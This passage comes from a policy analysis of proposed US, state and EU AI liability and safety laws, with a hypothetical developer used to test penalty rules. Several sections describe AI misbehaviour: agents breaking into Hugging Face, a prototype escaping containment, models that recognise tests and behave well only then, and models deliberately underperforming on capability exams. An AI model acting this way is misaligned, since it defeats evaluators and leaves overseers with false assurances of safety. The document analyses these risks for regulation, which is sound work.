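Two proposals from autumn 2026 would settle some of these questions by statute. One is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft would hold developers responsible for harm their agents caused even if the developers had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, and third parties are the people market pressure protects least.

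Senator Josh Hawley's plan would instead base liability on fault. Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes would face criminal penalties for hacking, according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced the bill around 1 October, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A year earlier, Hawley had joined Senator Dick Durbin on the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could sue over them as they would over a defective toy car, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025).

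The choice between fault and strict liability would matter a great deal in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. To prove recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, Hugging Face's lawyers would point to the June alert and the agents' takeover of the package service. OpenAI's lawyers would reply that the company had patched what it found before resuming the tests. Under strict liability, that argument would be irrelevant, and Hugging Face would have to show only that the models caused the damage and how much it cost.

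Four nonprofits have gone to court before a catastrophe has happened. On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They wrote in their complaint that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

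The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, alleging that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems. Private plaintiffs can use this law to obtain a court order but not damages, and only if they have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits therefore say that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement.

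If a court ordered a freeze on new AI models, the judge would have to do a regulator's job without a regulator's staff. Without a statute to set a threshold, the judge would have to decide which models count as new and what evidence of safety would end the freeze. People who oppose an AI regulator because they fear broad, unpredictable restrictions should probably prefer a statute to that outcome.

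### Using both

Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) found that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone. Because a regulator has imperfect information, it sets one minimum standard for everyone. Liability gives a developer with an unusually dangerous model a reason to exceed that minimum, while the minimum restrains companies that expect to escape a lawsuit or go bankrupt.

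Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) found in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that when companies cannot predict how much care a court will demand, a regulatory minimum can correct their mistakes, and the minimum can be lower than it would have to be without liability. This supports a fairly modest federal standard, provided that victims can still sue.

Some proposals would take away the right to sue developers. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes one approach in which companies receive immunity from lawsuits in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity could make developers more open, because their audit reports would no longer help people sue them. But it would also remove their financial reason to do more than the audit requires.

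Hawley and Trahan both favor combining the two. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal have a separate bill for a federal program to test advanced AI, and Trahan's office has also been working on the FRONTIER Act.

### Weak tests and fixed methods

Even if liability is not enough, mandatory tests might not help much, because evaluation is a young science. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether AI models could tell test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use. Passing a mandatory test could then give the public false confidence and the developer a defense in court.

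This is a strong argument against requiring every model to reach a single official score, but a weaker one against duties that don't depend on a score, such as securing the sandbox, reporting escapes and finding the cause of an alert before resuming a dangerous run. Those were the weak points in the OpenAI case. At the September Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, asked Congress to require evaluations during development and internal use, a requirement that would have covered the July runs.

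Hobbhahn also recommended preserving agents' "chain of thought", the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Investigators benefit from readable reasoning today, but if a safer kind of model reasoned in some other form, a law that required written reasoning could keep developers from switching to it.

Legislators can keep safety rules from becoming outdated by writing a broad duty of care. In September senators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking "reasonable" steps, a standard that can change as methods improve. But Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable, and developers might not know either. It seems a fair compromise to set specific requirements for containment and reporting, which change slowly, and a general duty for testing, which changes fast.

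### The advantage to large companies

Critics also suspect that large developers want regulation to burden smaller competitors. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Vice President JD Vance had asked in Paris that February whether safety rules that an incumbent requests would benefit the public or the incumbent.

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller developer's budget. A program costing $20 million a year would take 20% of a $100 million annual budget but only 0.2% of a $10 billion one. However, most of the duties in the FRONTIER Act begin only after a developer has spent $1 billion on AI over three years. A company at that threshold would spend an average of about $333 million a year, and the same program would take 6% of that. The company would notice the cost but could probably survive it.

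A threshold doesn't prevent large companies from influencing the rules. They can send more experts to a rulemaking than anyone else, and they may propose standards that match what they already do. Large companies also disagree with each other about regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI.

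### The race with China

Republican senators at the September hearing mostly stressed competition. Joni Ernst of Iowa said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." In the payoff table, the worry is that B is a Chinese company, so an American penalty would make A test but would not affect B, which would release at once and take the larger share.

How much mandatory standards would reduce the American lead in AI depends on what they require. If each model waits one month for review while the developer keeps working on the next, American releases come one month late, but the delay does not grow with each generation. A halt to development would shrink the lead for as long as the halt lasted. Some safety requirements would protect the lead, especially a requirement to guard model weights against theft.

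Senate Majority Leader John Thune, also a Republican, thinks Congress can guard against the gravest threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. That looks right for short tests and better security. The objection that China would gain ground is serious for a long pause, and the obvious remedy would be an agreement between the U.S. and Chinese governments, which a federal penalty cannot replace.

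### Positions in late 2026

President Trump said on 14 September that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools, which suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules. Swenson noted that he later showed some openness to guardrails. Administration officials have also sought federal preemption of state AI laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Preemption could undermine a reliance on lawsuits, because most injury law is state law and a broad enough preemption clause could block some claims.

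An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Roll Call said the company wants federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". The statement commits OpenAI to little because it includes no specific duty or penalty. Anthropic was more specific in 2025, when it supported a state bill but said it would have preferred a federal law. Many AI companies also want federal rules to replace differing state rules, so support for "federal legislation" can mean support for preempting state laws as much as support for penalties.

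Among Democrats, Senator Andy Kim said voluntary commitments risked being "empty declarations", and Senator Amy Klobuchar wants to require developers to test their models with government experts. Among safety organizations, Apollo Research has asked for mandatory evaluations, while Public Citizen and its fellow plaintiffs want development to stop.

### Public opinion

Polls have found broad support for regulation, though the answers depend on the choice offered. In a spring 2025 survey, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technology and national security, asked Americans whether the government should prioritize maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

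For an April 2025 report, the Pew Research Center asked people whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough and 21% said too far. The gap is smaller than in Gallup's poll, perhaps because Pew's question did not mention safety or data security, which few people oppose.

Both surveys came before the Hugging Face break-in, and neither question mentioned China or penalties. They are good evidence that most Americans want AI rules and would accept some delay, but weaker evidence of support for mandatory frontier testing, because someone worried mainly about privacy or deepfakes could have given the same answers.

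## What a standard can require and what counts as failing to address a risk

Congress could write a mandatory safety standard in at least six ways. Going roughly from weakest to strongest, it could require developers to:

- publish information about their models and tests;
- write a safety framework and follow it;
- include minimum contents, set by a regulator, in that framework;
- pass specified tests;
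- take reasonable care;
- obtain approval before releasing a model.

The order is rough, since a lenient approval process can demand less than a strict test. What the government has to prove also varies by duty. In a civil penalty case, it normally has to show that a violation is more likely than not.

### Disclosure and self-written frameworks

Under a disclosure law, the government must prove that a developer withheld required information or published something false, whether or not the model is dangerous. The 22 July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, for example, requires any frontier developer that deploys a new frontier model to publish a report covering each catastrophic-risk assessment it made under its framework, with the results. But only large developers must have a framework, so a smaller one could truthfully report that it had made no such assessments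 and launch its model the same day.

If developers must write a framework and follow it, the government has to prove that a developer broke a commitment in its own document, so the case depends on the wording. "We will not release a model that scores above 60%" is easy to enforce, but a brief meeting would satisfy "we will consider high scores before release". A developer can also change the wording. The July text allows 30 days to justify a material change, so a developer could raise a threshold, release the model the next day and give its reasons four weeks later.

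According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois combine these two duties with incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks that is too weak. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, and that government should have the final say on standards.

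### Minimum requirements and specified tests

When a regulator sets minimum contents for a framework, the government can prove a violation by showing that the framework omits something the rule requires. This is often the simplest case to win, because both documents are public. But a developer could include every required topic and say little about each. If the rule required "a threshold for biological weapons", the developer could pick one that no model will reach for years. To prevent this, the regulator would have to set some thresholds itself, which takes technical staff. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critical essay on the bill, predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office".

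The July text also has a drafting gap. Section 3(b) directs the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. Section 4(a) requires developers to write and follow a framework but never mentions those minimums, and the penalty in section 4 covers only violations of "this section". The sponsors clearly meant the minimums to apply to the frameworks required by section 4(a). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes frameworks as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements". A court would probably agree, since the minimums would otherwise have little effect. Still, a developer facing daily fines would argue that it had broken only a section 3 rule, which carries no penalty. A cross-reference in section 4(a) would settle the matter.

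If a standard specifies tests, the government must prove that the developer didn't run one or that it released a model that failed one. A developer could comply by preparing the model for that test alone, for example by training it to refuse the known questions about weapons but not rephrased versions of them. Fixed tests also go out of date. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving technical criteria out of the statute. He writes in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that criteria that suit current models will become "at best quantitatively misguided".

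### Reasonable care and approval before release

Under a duty of care, the government must prove what a reasonable developer would have done and that the defendant did less. Both sides would hire experts. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that a proposal under discussion in September would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Such a duty has the great advantage of covering dangers nobody thought to list in the statute.

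A developer could prepare for a reasonable-care case by collecting favorable memos from consultants, or defend itself by pointing out that its competitors do no more. American courts do not always accept the second argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. The precedent could matter for AI, because the study by Stelling and colleagues found that even developers' combined best practices fell well short.

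If developers need approval before release, the government only has to prove that a developer released a model without it. The harder dispute comes before release, when the developer has to convince the regulator that the model is safe enough. A developer could run ten tests and submit only the seven with good results, or get approval for one version and then alter it. Congress has shown little interest in requiring approval. IAPP's *A View from DC* pointed out that the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. The July text adds a power to suspend a model in an emergency, but developers still don't need anyone's approval to release one.

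The executive branch has come closer to requiring approval. According to ARI, in June 2026 federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a "de facto" licensing scheme. The effect on the companies may have been similar to licensing, but a real licensing system has published criteria and a right of appeal, so a developer knows how to qualify and how to challenge a wrong decision.

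### One launch and four kinds of failure

A developer can fail to address a risk by not evaluating it, evaluating it poorly, falsely reporting the results, or ignoring warning signs from a sound evaluation. The law may treat these failures very differently, even when the same dangerous model reaches the public.

A hypothetical very large developer, Alder, plans to launch a model on 1 June. Under its framework, a model reaches the biological-weapons threshold if novices using it average at least 60% on a laboratory-planning exam written by specialists. Alder promises to give the exam before every launch and to hold back any model that reaches the threshold until its safeguards are adequate. In April, novices using an unfinished version of the model averaged 57%.

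If Alder skipped the final test to keep its launch date, the government could easily show that Alder broke its framework, because Alder promised the test there and would have no results. Under a disclosure law alone, Alder would avoid a penalty if it admitted that it hadn't run the test.

Alternatively, Alder might give the exam to only 12 novices, who average 52%. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 62%, so the true average could well be above the threshold. With 100 novices and the same average, the interval would run from about 49% to 55%. The government would need an expert to explain in court why 12 novices were too few, and Alder would reply that its framework never specified how many people should take the exam. A rule requiring the whole interval to lie below the threshold would make the violation obvious.

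In a third version, 100 novices average 63% and Alder publishes 53%. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the government would have to prove that the figure in the launch report was wrong and that Alder knew it. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation. The bill also prohibits knowingly conveying a false impression, so Alder would probably break the law if it published a favorable 12-person trial and left out the larger one. The bill would let Alder redact a score to protect public safety, but Alder would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The prohibition covers only launch reports. If Alder lied in its periodic summaries of internal risk, the government would have to rely on the general federal law against making false statements to officials.

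Finally, Alder might give a sound exam, publish the score of 63% and launch on time anyway because a competitor is about to release its own model. Alder's executives declare the safeguards adequate, although its testers have found a way around them. Everything in the launch report is true. Whether Alder has broken its framework depends on what "adequate" means and who decides. Under a duty of care, the government would have a strong case because the testers' findings prove that Alder knew about the problem.

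| Would Alder have violated a duty to ... | No exam | Poor exam | False report | Ignored warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disclose? | Not if it admitted it | Not if it described the exam accurately | Yes | No |
| follow its own framework? | Yes | Probably not | Depends on "adequate" | Depends on "adequate" |
| meet minimum requirements? | Yes, if the rule requires an exam | Yes, if the rule sets a sample size | Yes, if the rule requires a hold | Yes, if the rule requires a hold |
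| score below 60% on a set exam? | Yes | Yes, if the protocol requires more people | Yes | Yes |
| take reasonable care? | Very likely | Arguably | Very likely | Very likely |
| obtain approval? | Only if it launched without it | Only if it launched without it | Yes, if it deceived the regulator | Only if it launched without it |

The penalty for having no evaluation has to be at least as heavy as the penalty for disregarding a bad result, even though ignoring a clear warning is arguably worse than failing to look for one. If disregarding a bad result carried a much heavier penalty, developers would have a reason not to test. Suppose Alder would owe $500 million for launching after a failed exam and $10 million for skipping the exam. If it already had a score of 57%, it would save money by skipping the exam.

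### How the FRONTIER Act weighs benefits against risk

A duty to act on a warning requires some way to decide how much risk is too much. The U.S. House bill requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and L the loss it would cause, the condition is roughly B > pL.

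This comparison is sensibly meant to stop a verifier from demanding zero risk from a model that might help cure diseases. But it compares only total benefits with total risk, and leaves out whether another safeguard would be worth its cost. Suppose a model has $40 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $3 trillion in damage, for an expected loss of $30 billion. The model would pass even if Alder could remove the whole risk with a $1 billion safeguard and chose not to.

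Ordinary negligence law would treat that choice differently. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Learned Hand described a party as careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm the precaution would prevent. The $1 billion safeguard would prevent $30 billion in expected harm, so Alder would have to adopt it. The bill's definition allows a very useful model to be needlessly dangerous. Congress could fix this by also requiring every safeguard whose benefits clearly exceed its cost.

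The calculation also depends on numbers that nobody has. If an engineered pandemic kills a million people and each life counts as $13 million, close to figures federal agencies have used, the loss is $13 trillion. A model with $40 billion in benefits then passes if the probability of the pandemic is below about 0.3%. Alder's exam measures how much the model helps novices with laboratory planning, but the probability of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out and whether they can get the materials. An evaluator who knew the exam score perfectly would still have trouble telling a probability of 0.1% from one of 1%, and the legal result would depend on the difference.

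Another criticism, made by ARI president Brad Carson in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, is that companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems would perform the cost-benefit analysis themselves. He is right about the decision to launch, but afterwards a licensed independent verifier judges a very large developer's safeguards against the bill's standard. Carson's objection is strongest for developers in the middle tier because, as King notes, they face only an auditor who checks whether they followed their own frameworks.

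### Rejecting a verifier's recommended fix

Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, says the bill holds AI companies and verifiers to a single public standard of adequate mitigation. The bill's text supports this for verifiers but is much weaker for developers. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it has verified fall short of the standard, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

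Section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill lists duties that carry civil penalties. A very large developer must retain a verifier, give it access, respond to its reports, obtain extra assessments when the Under Secretary requires them, and publish redacted reports. The list does not include a duty to meet the mitigation standard.

Suppose Alder's verifier reports that the safeguards are inadequate and recommends withdrawing the model until Alder has rebuilt them. The bill then sets out this procedure:

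1. Within 14 days of receiving the report, Alder describes to the verifier the actions it "has taken or intends to take" to implement the fixes.
2. Within seven days of receiving that description, the verifier gives Alder a signed opinion on whether the actions are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, Alder sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, including the verifier's opinion.

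Alder could answer that it intends to do nothing, receive an opinion that this is inadequate, and forward the opinion on time. On the most natural reading, it would have met every deadline and violated nothing in section 5.

Government lawyers would have some textual arguments. Alder must describe actions "to implement" the fixes, which implies that it will implement something. Section 5(b), which is on the penalty list, mentions "corrective action obligations". To get a license, a verifier must also submit a procedure for "prescribing" corrective action, which suggests more than advice.

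These arguments would probably fail. The sentence in section 5(b) applies existing obligations to the internal use of models, and nothing else in section 5 requires a developer to carry out a fix. The drafters also anticipated that developers might refuse. They let a verifier keep its license when a model falls short because the developer did not implement an adequate recommendation, but they wrote no matching penalty for the developer.

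Alder would run a greater legal risk by making a false promise. If it told the Under Secretary that it would rebuild the safeguards without intending to, it would owe a penalty for a material misrepresentation. If it meant the promise but later dropped the plan, the verifier would have to issue a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that Alder's statement was no longer accurate. Alder would then have to respond again, but it could still refuse.

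The government has a better case under section 4. A very large developer must also obey the rules for large developers, including the duty in section 4(a) to "comply with" its framework. Alder promised to hold back any model above the threshold until its safeguards were adequate. It released one that scored 63%, and a licensed verifier has now found the safeguards inadequate. That would be strong evidence of a violation, whatever Alder's executives say. But if the framework had let the chief executive accept the remaining risk, or if Alder had changed the threshold to 70% before the launch, the case would probably fail.

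The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap by rule. The minimum requirements could make every developer with a verifier promise in its framework to carry out recommended fixes, or to withhold the model while it disputes them. The rules must cover certain topics "at a minimum", which leaves room for more. Developers would argue that Congress left this duty out of section 5 and did not intend an official to add it to section 4.

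It would be safer for Congress to write into section 5 a duty to carry out the fix or adopt an alternative that the verifier accepts. But verifiers make mistakes, and a duty to obey them would give one private company a great deal of power over another's product, so developers would need a quick way to appeal to the Under Secretary.

The drafters should also correct the penalty list in section 5. It includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and imposes no duty on developers. It omits the duties to keep records and to give the government unredacted reports on request, so the Attorney General could seek an injunction against a developer that broke either duty, but not a civil penalty.

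If the danger is imminent, the verifier must refer a refusal to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Because any foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe counts as a catastrophic risk, the Secretary could argue that an unrepaired safeguard on a released model presents a catastrophic risk now. That reading would make the emergency power much broader than its name suggests, and a developer would surely contest it.

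### Models that recognize tests

All of these duties depend to some extent on evaluations, and models can often recognize a test, as Needham and colleagues found.

Suppose a model tries to get around its restrictions in 5% of real tasks, but recognizes 80% of test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see the bad behavior in only 1% of test tasks, so the model would pass under a legal limit of 2% even though it exceeds that limit in real use.

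Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during them. Engineers had written that software, and American law already prohibited such "defeat devices". A language model may learn to recognize tests without its developer intending it, so a law against deliberate cheating would not be enough.

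Penalties can make the problem worse. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, describes two ways a developer might reduce the escapes it has to report. It could train its models to stop trying to escape, or end up with models that try only when nobody is watching. Officials would see fewer reports in either case. The essay argues that training against misbehavior mostly selects for quieter misbehavior, since developers can train only against what they detect. How often this happens is an empirical question, but a regulator should not treat a drop in reported incidents as proof of safety.

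Tests of dangerous knowledge are less vulnerable to this problem than tests of behavior, because the model would have to hide an ability on purpose. The U.S. House of Representatives bill may cover that case. It would require developers to report a model that deceives them to defeat their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that deliberately did badly on a biology exam could meet this definition, but the developer would have to notice the deception before it could report it.

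A test result showing that a model is dangerous is more reliable than one suggesting that it is safe. If novices score 63% with Alder's model, the model can clearly help them that much. If they score 40%, the model may be weak, it may be performing below its ability, or the testers may have used it badly. A determined user with six months to practice might get more out of it. A legislature can so attach firm duties to a dangerous result, such as withholding the model and notifying the regulator, but it should be much more cautious about giving a developer legal protection for a reassuring one. ARI similarly argues that compliance with a federal regime should create neither immunity nor a presumption against liability.

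This approach would produce some false alarms. An exam might overstate the danger because planning an experiment on paper is easier than carrying it out. A developer should be able to challenge a bad result with better evidence, such as a supervised study of harmless laboratory tasks, while the model stays on hold.

### Models used only inside the company

Many of the duties described so far begin when a developer releases a model. But developers use their models before release, to write code and run experiments, among other things, and may never release some of them. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the most capable models at any moment are the ones running inside the laboratories. One of them could escape and attack other systems, as OpenAI's unreleased research prototype did in July, or a thief could steal its weights.

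A requirement for approval before release, the strongest duty on the list, would not apply to such a model. Neither would the launch report requirement in the U.S. House of Representatives bill, because a developer must publish a report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation.

Other parts of the bill do cover internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. Every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepts, the developer must send a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. A very large developer's verifier must examine those risks too, and the Secretary of Commerce can suspend internal use in an emergency.

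The quarterly summary may come too late. If Alder began using a powerful model on 2 January, the government might first read about its risks at the end of March. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in 13 days after the intrusion began, so an end-of-quarter summary could have helped officials learn from the incident but not prevent it. The bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting a loss of control is shorter, but it also applies only after control has been lost.

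Well-funded laboratories without products present a larger gap. King notes that a research venture could spend more than $10 billion without earning enough revenue to count as a very large developer. If it earned less than $50 million over three years, it wouldn't count as a large one either. The basic duties to publish launch reports and report incidents only partly close this loophole, although *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* regards it as fixed because those duties have no revenue minimum. If such a laboratory kept its model to itself, it would have no launch to report and would have to tell the government nothing until an incident occurred. It would need no framework, auditor or quarterly summary, even if it had the most capable model in the world.

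Congress could close that gap by letting either revenue or spending qualify a developer for the higher tiers, as King recommends for the top one. Choosing when to require testing would be harder. A developer may save hundreds of intermediate versions of a model during training, and fully evaluating each one would be expensive and delay the work. Testing only the finished model would miss versions that employees and automated agents were already using. A workable rule might require an evaluation before a model can run on company systems without close supervision, and another whenever its capabilities increase substantially. The government could then prove a violation from the company's access records and test logs, without showing that anyone outside the company had used the model.

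## State and European laws that already carry penalties

Alder, the hypothetical developer with the biology exam, could face a fine under state or European law even if Congress does not act. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has allowed fines on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

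The three state laws share most of their wording: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which is a database copy of the California statute, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European law is broader, and its maximum fine for the biggest companies is more than a thousand times as large as theirs.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
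|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can owe a penalty | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Any company placing a general-purpose model on the EU market |
| Main duties | Framework, launch reports, quarterly summaries of internal risk, truthful statements, incident reports within 15 days | Same, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus an ownership statement | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; for the most capable models also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security |
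| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day over the ownership statement | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who brings the case | Attorney general | Attorney general; a financial services office for the daily penalty | Attorney general; the emergency management agency for the daily penalty | European Commission |
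| Higher for repetition? | No | Yes | Yes | No set increase |
| Dates | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |

### What the states punish

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under SB 53, a large developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or departing from its own framework. New York and Illinois adopted penalties for the same violations, and Illinois added one for skipping the audit.

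Under the framework duty, California could fine Alder for skipping the exam it had promised, but probably not for testing only 12 people.

California's SB 53 is tougher than the FRONTIER Act on false reports, because the state would not have to prove that Alder knew its figure was wrong. A materially false or misleading statement would be enough, unless Alder made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. SB 53 also covers any statement about catastrophic risk, not only launch reports, so an executive could break it in an interview.

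California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. This difference in wording could matter in court, because a one-paragraph answer on securing model weights might satisfy California's law but not New York's.

New York's shorter reporting deadline is less of an improvement on California's than it looks. If the Hugging Face break-in had counted as a reportable incident, and the clock had started when OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, the deadline would have been 3 August in California and 22 July in New York. OpenAI publicly disclosed the break-in before either date, and neither deadline would have made it notice the break-in sooner.

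### Duties without a penalty

All three laws also require smaller frontier developers to publish basic launch reports, report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each law applies only to a "large frontier developer", so a laboratory with $400 million in revenue could conceal a serious incident and owe nothing under that clause.

California's attorney general might still sue such a laboratory under the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices in general. The maximum penalty is only $2,500 per violation.

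Members of the public cannot seek any of the main penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits based on their acts, and California reserves its civil penalty for the attorney general. If an attorney general lacks the staff or the will to bring a case against a large employer, nobody else can bring it.

Employees are a partial exception. California lets staff who work on critical safety risks sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Illinois protects the same group but has no equivalent rules on fees and proof. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

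None of the three acts expressly gives the state power to hold back or withdraw a dangerous model. The closest provision, in New York and Illinois, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts. The specific penalty for breaking this license-like rule is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs.

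### First, later and continuing violations

New York's legislature originally passed maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The final version cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) noted that Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million. She signed the final text on 27 March 2026.

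Neither New York nor Illinois defines a "subsequent" violation. Suppose a developer publishes a false score in March, misses an incident deadline in April and fails to follow its framework in May, and the attorney general sues over all three at once. If "subsequent" means later in time, the maximum is $7 million. If it means a violation after a court has found an earlier one, the maximum is probably $3 million, the same as in California. The first reading fits the wording slightly better, but a judge could reasonably think a company deserves the higher penalty only after a warning.

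It is also unclear whether a developer that publishes its framework 200 days late has committed one violation or 200. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws, unlike the June draft in Congress, do not clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day, so several violations might count on the same day. In New York and Illinois, a court would probably treat the late framework as one violation, because legislators wrote a daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement but not for a missing framework.

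### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York put a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge of its law and let that office write rules. The office may consider additional reporting requirements, including having frameworks sent to the state, if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. New York's requirements could therefore grow without another vote in the legislature. California's emergency services office has no comparable general power.

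Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the annual outside audit as the law's main departure from the other two laws. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents.

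Even so, the audit is narrower than the one in the FRONTIER Act. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could get a clean report.

The state also receives only a redacted copy of the audit, because the developer may remove material to protect trade secrets or security even when the attorney general asks for the report. The attorney general therefore has to prove a violation with less information than the company's own auditor has.

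### A fixed cap and a share of turnover

A $1 million cap on fines equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just crossed the states' $500 million threshold. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it equals 0.002%, or about ten minutes of revenue.

The maximum EU fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. For companies with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, which would be 30% of turnover for a company with €50 million.

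Turnover is an imperfect measure of a developer's size. A conglomerate's turnover includes businesses unrelated to AI, while a research laboratory may have raised billions from investors but have almost no sales. The laboratory's maximum European fine would be €15 million, which is more than it would owe in the United States, where the states' main penalties do not apply to developers with revenue below $500 million.

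A fixed cap is easier to predict and to insure against. Because it applies to each violation, a state that alleges many false statements could ask for far more than $1 million, but the prosecutor would have to prove each one. The European formula can produce a large fine from one serious failure.

### How the Commission reaches a fine

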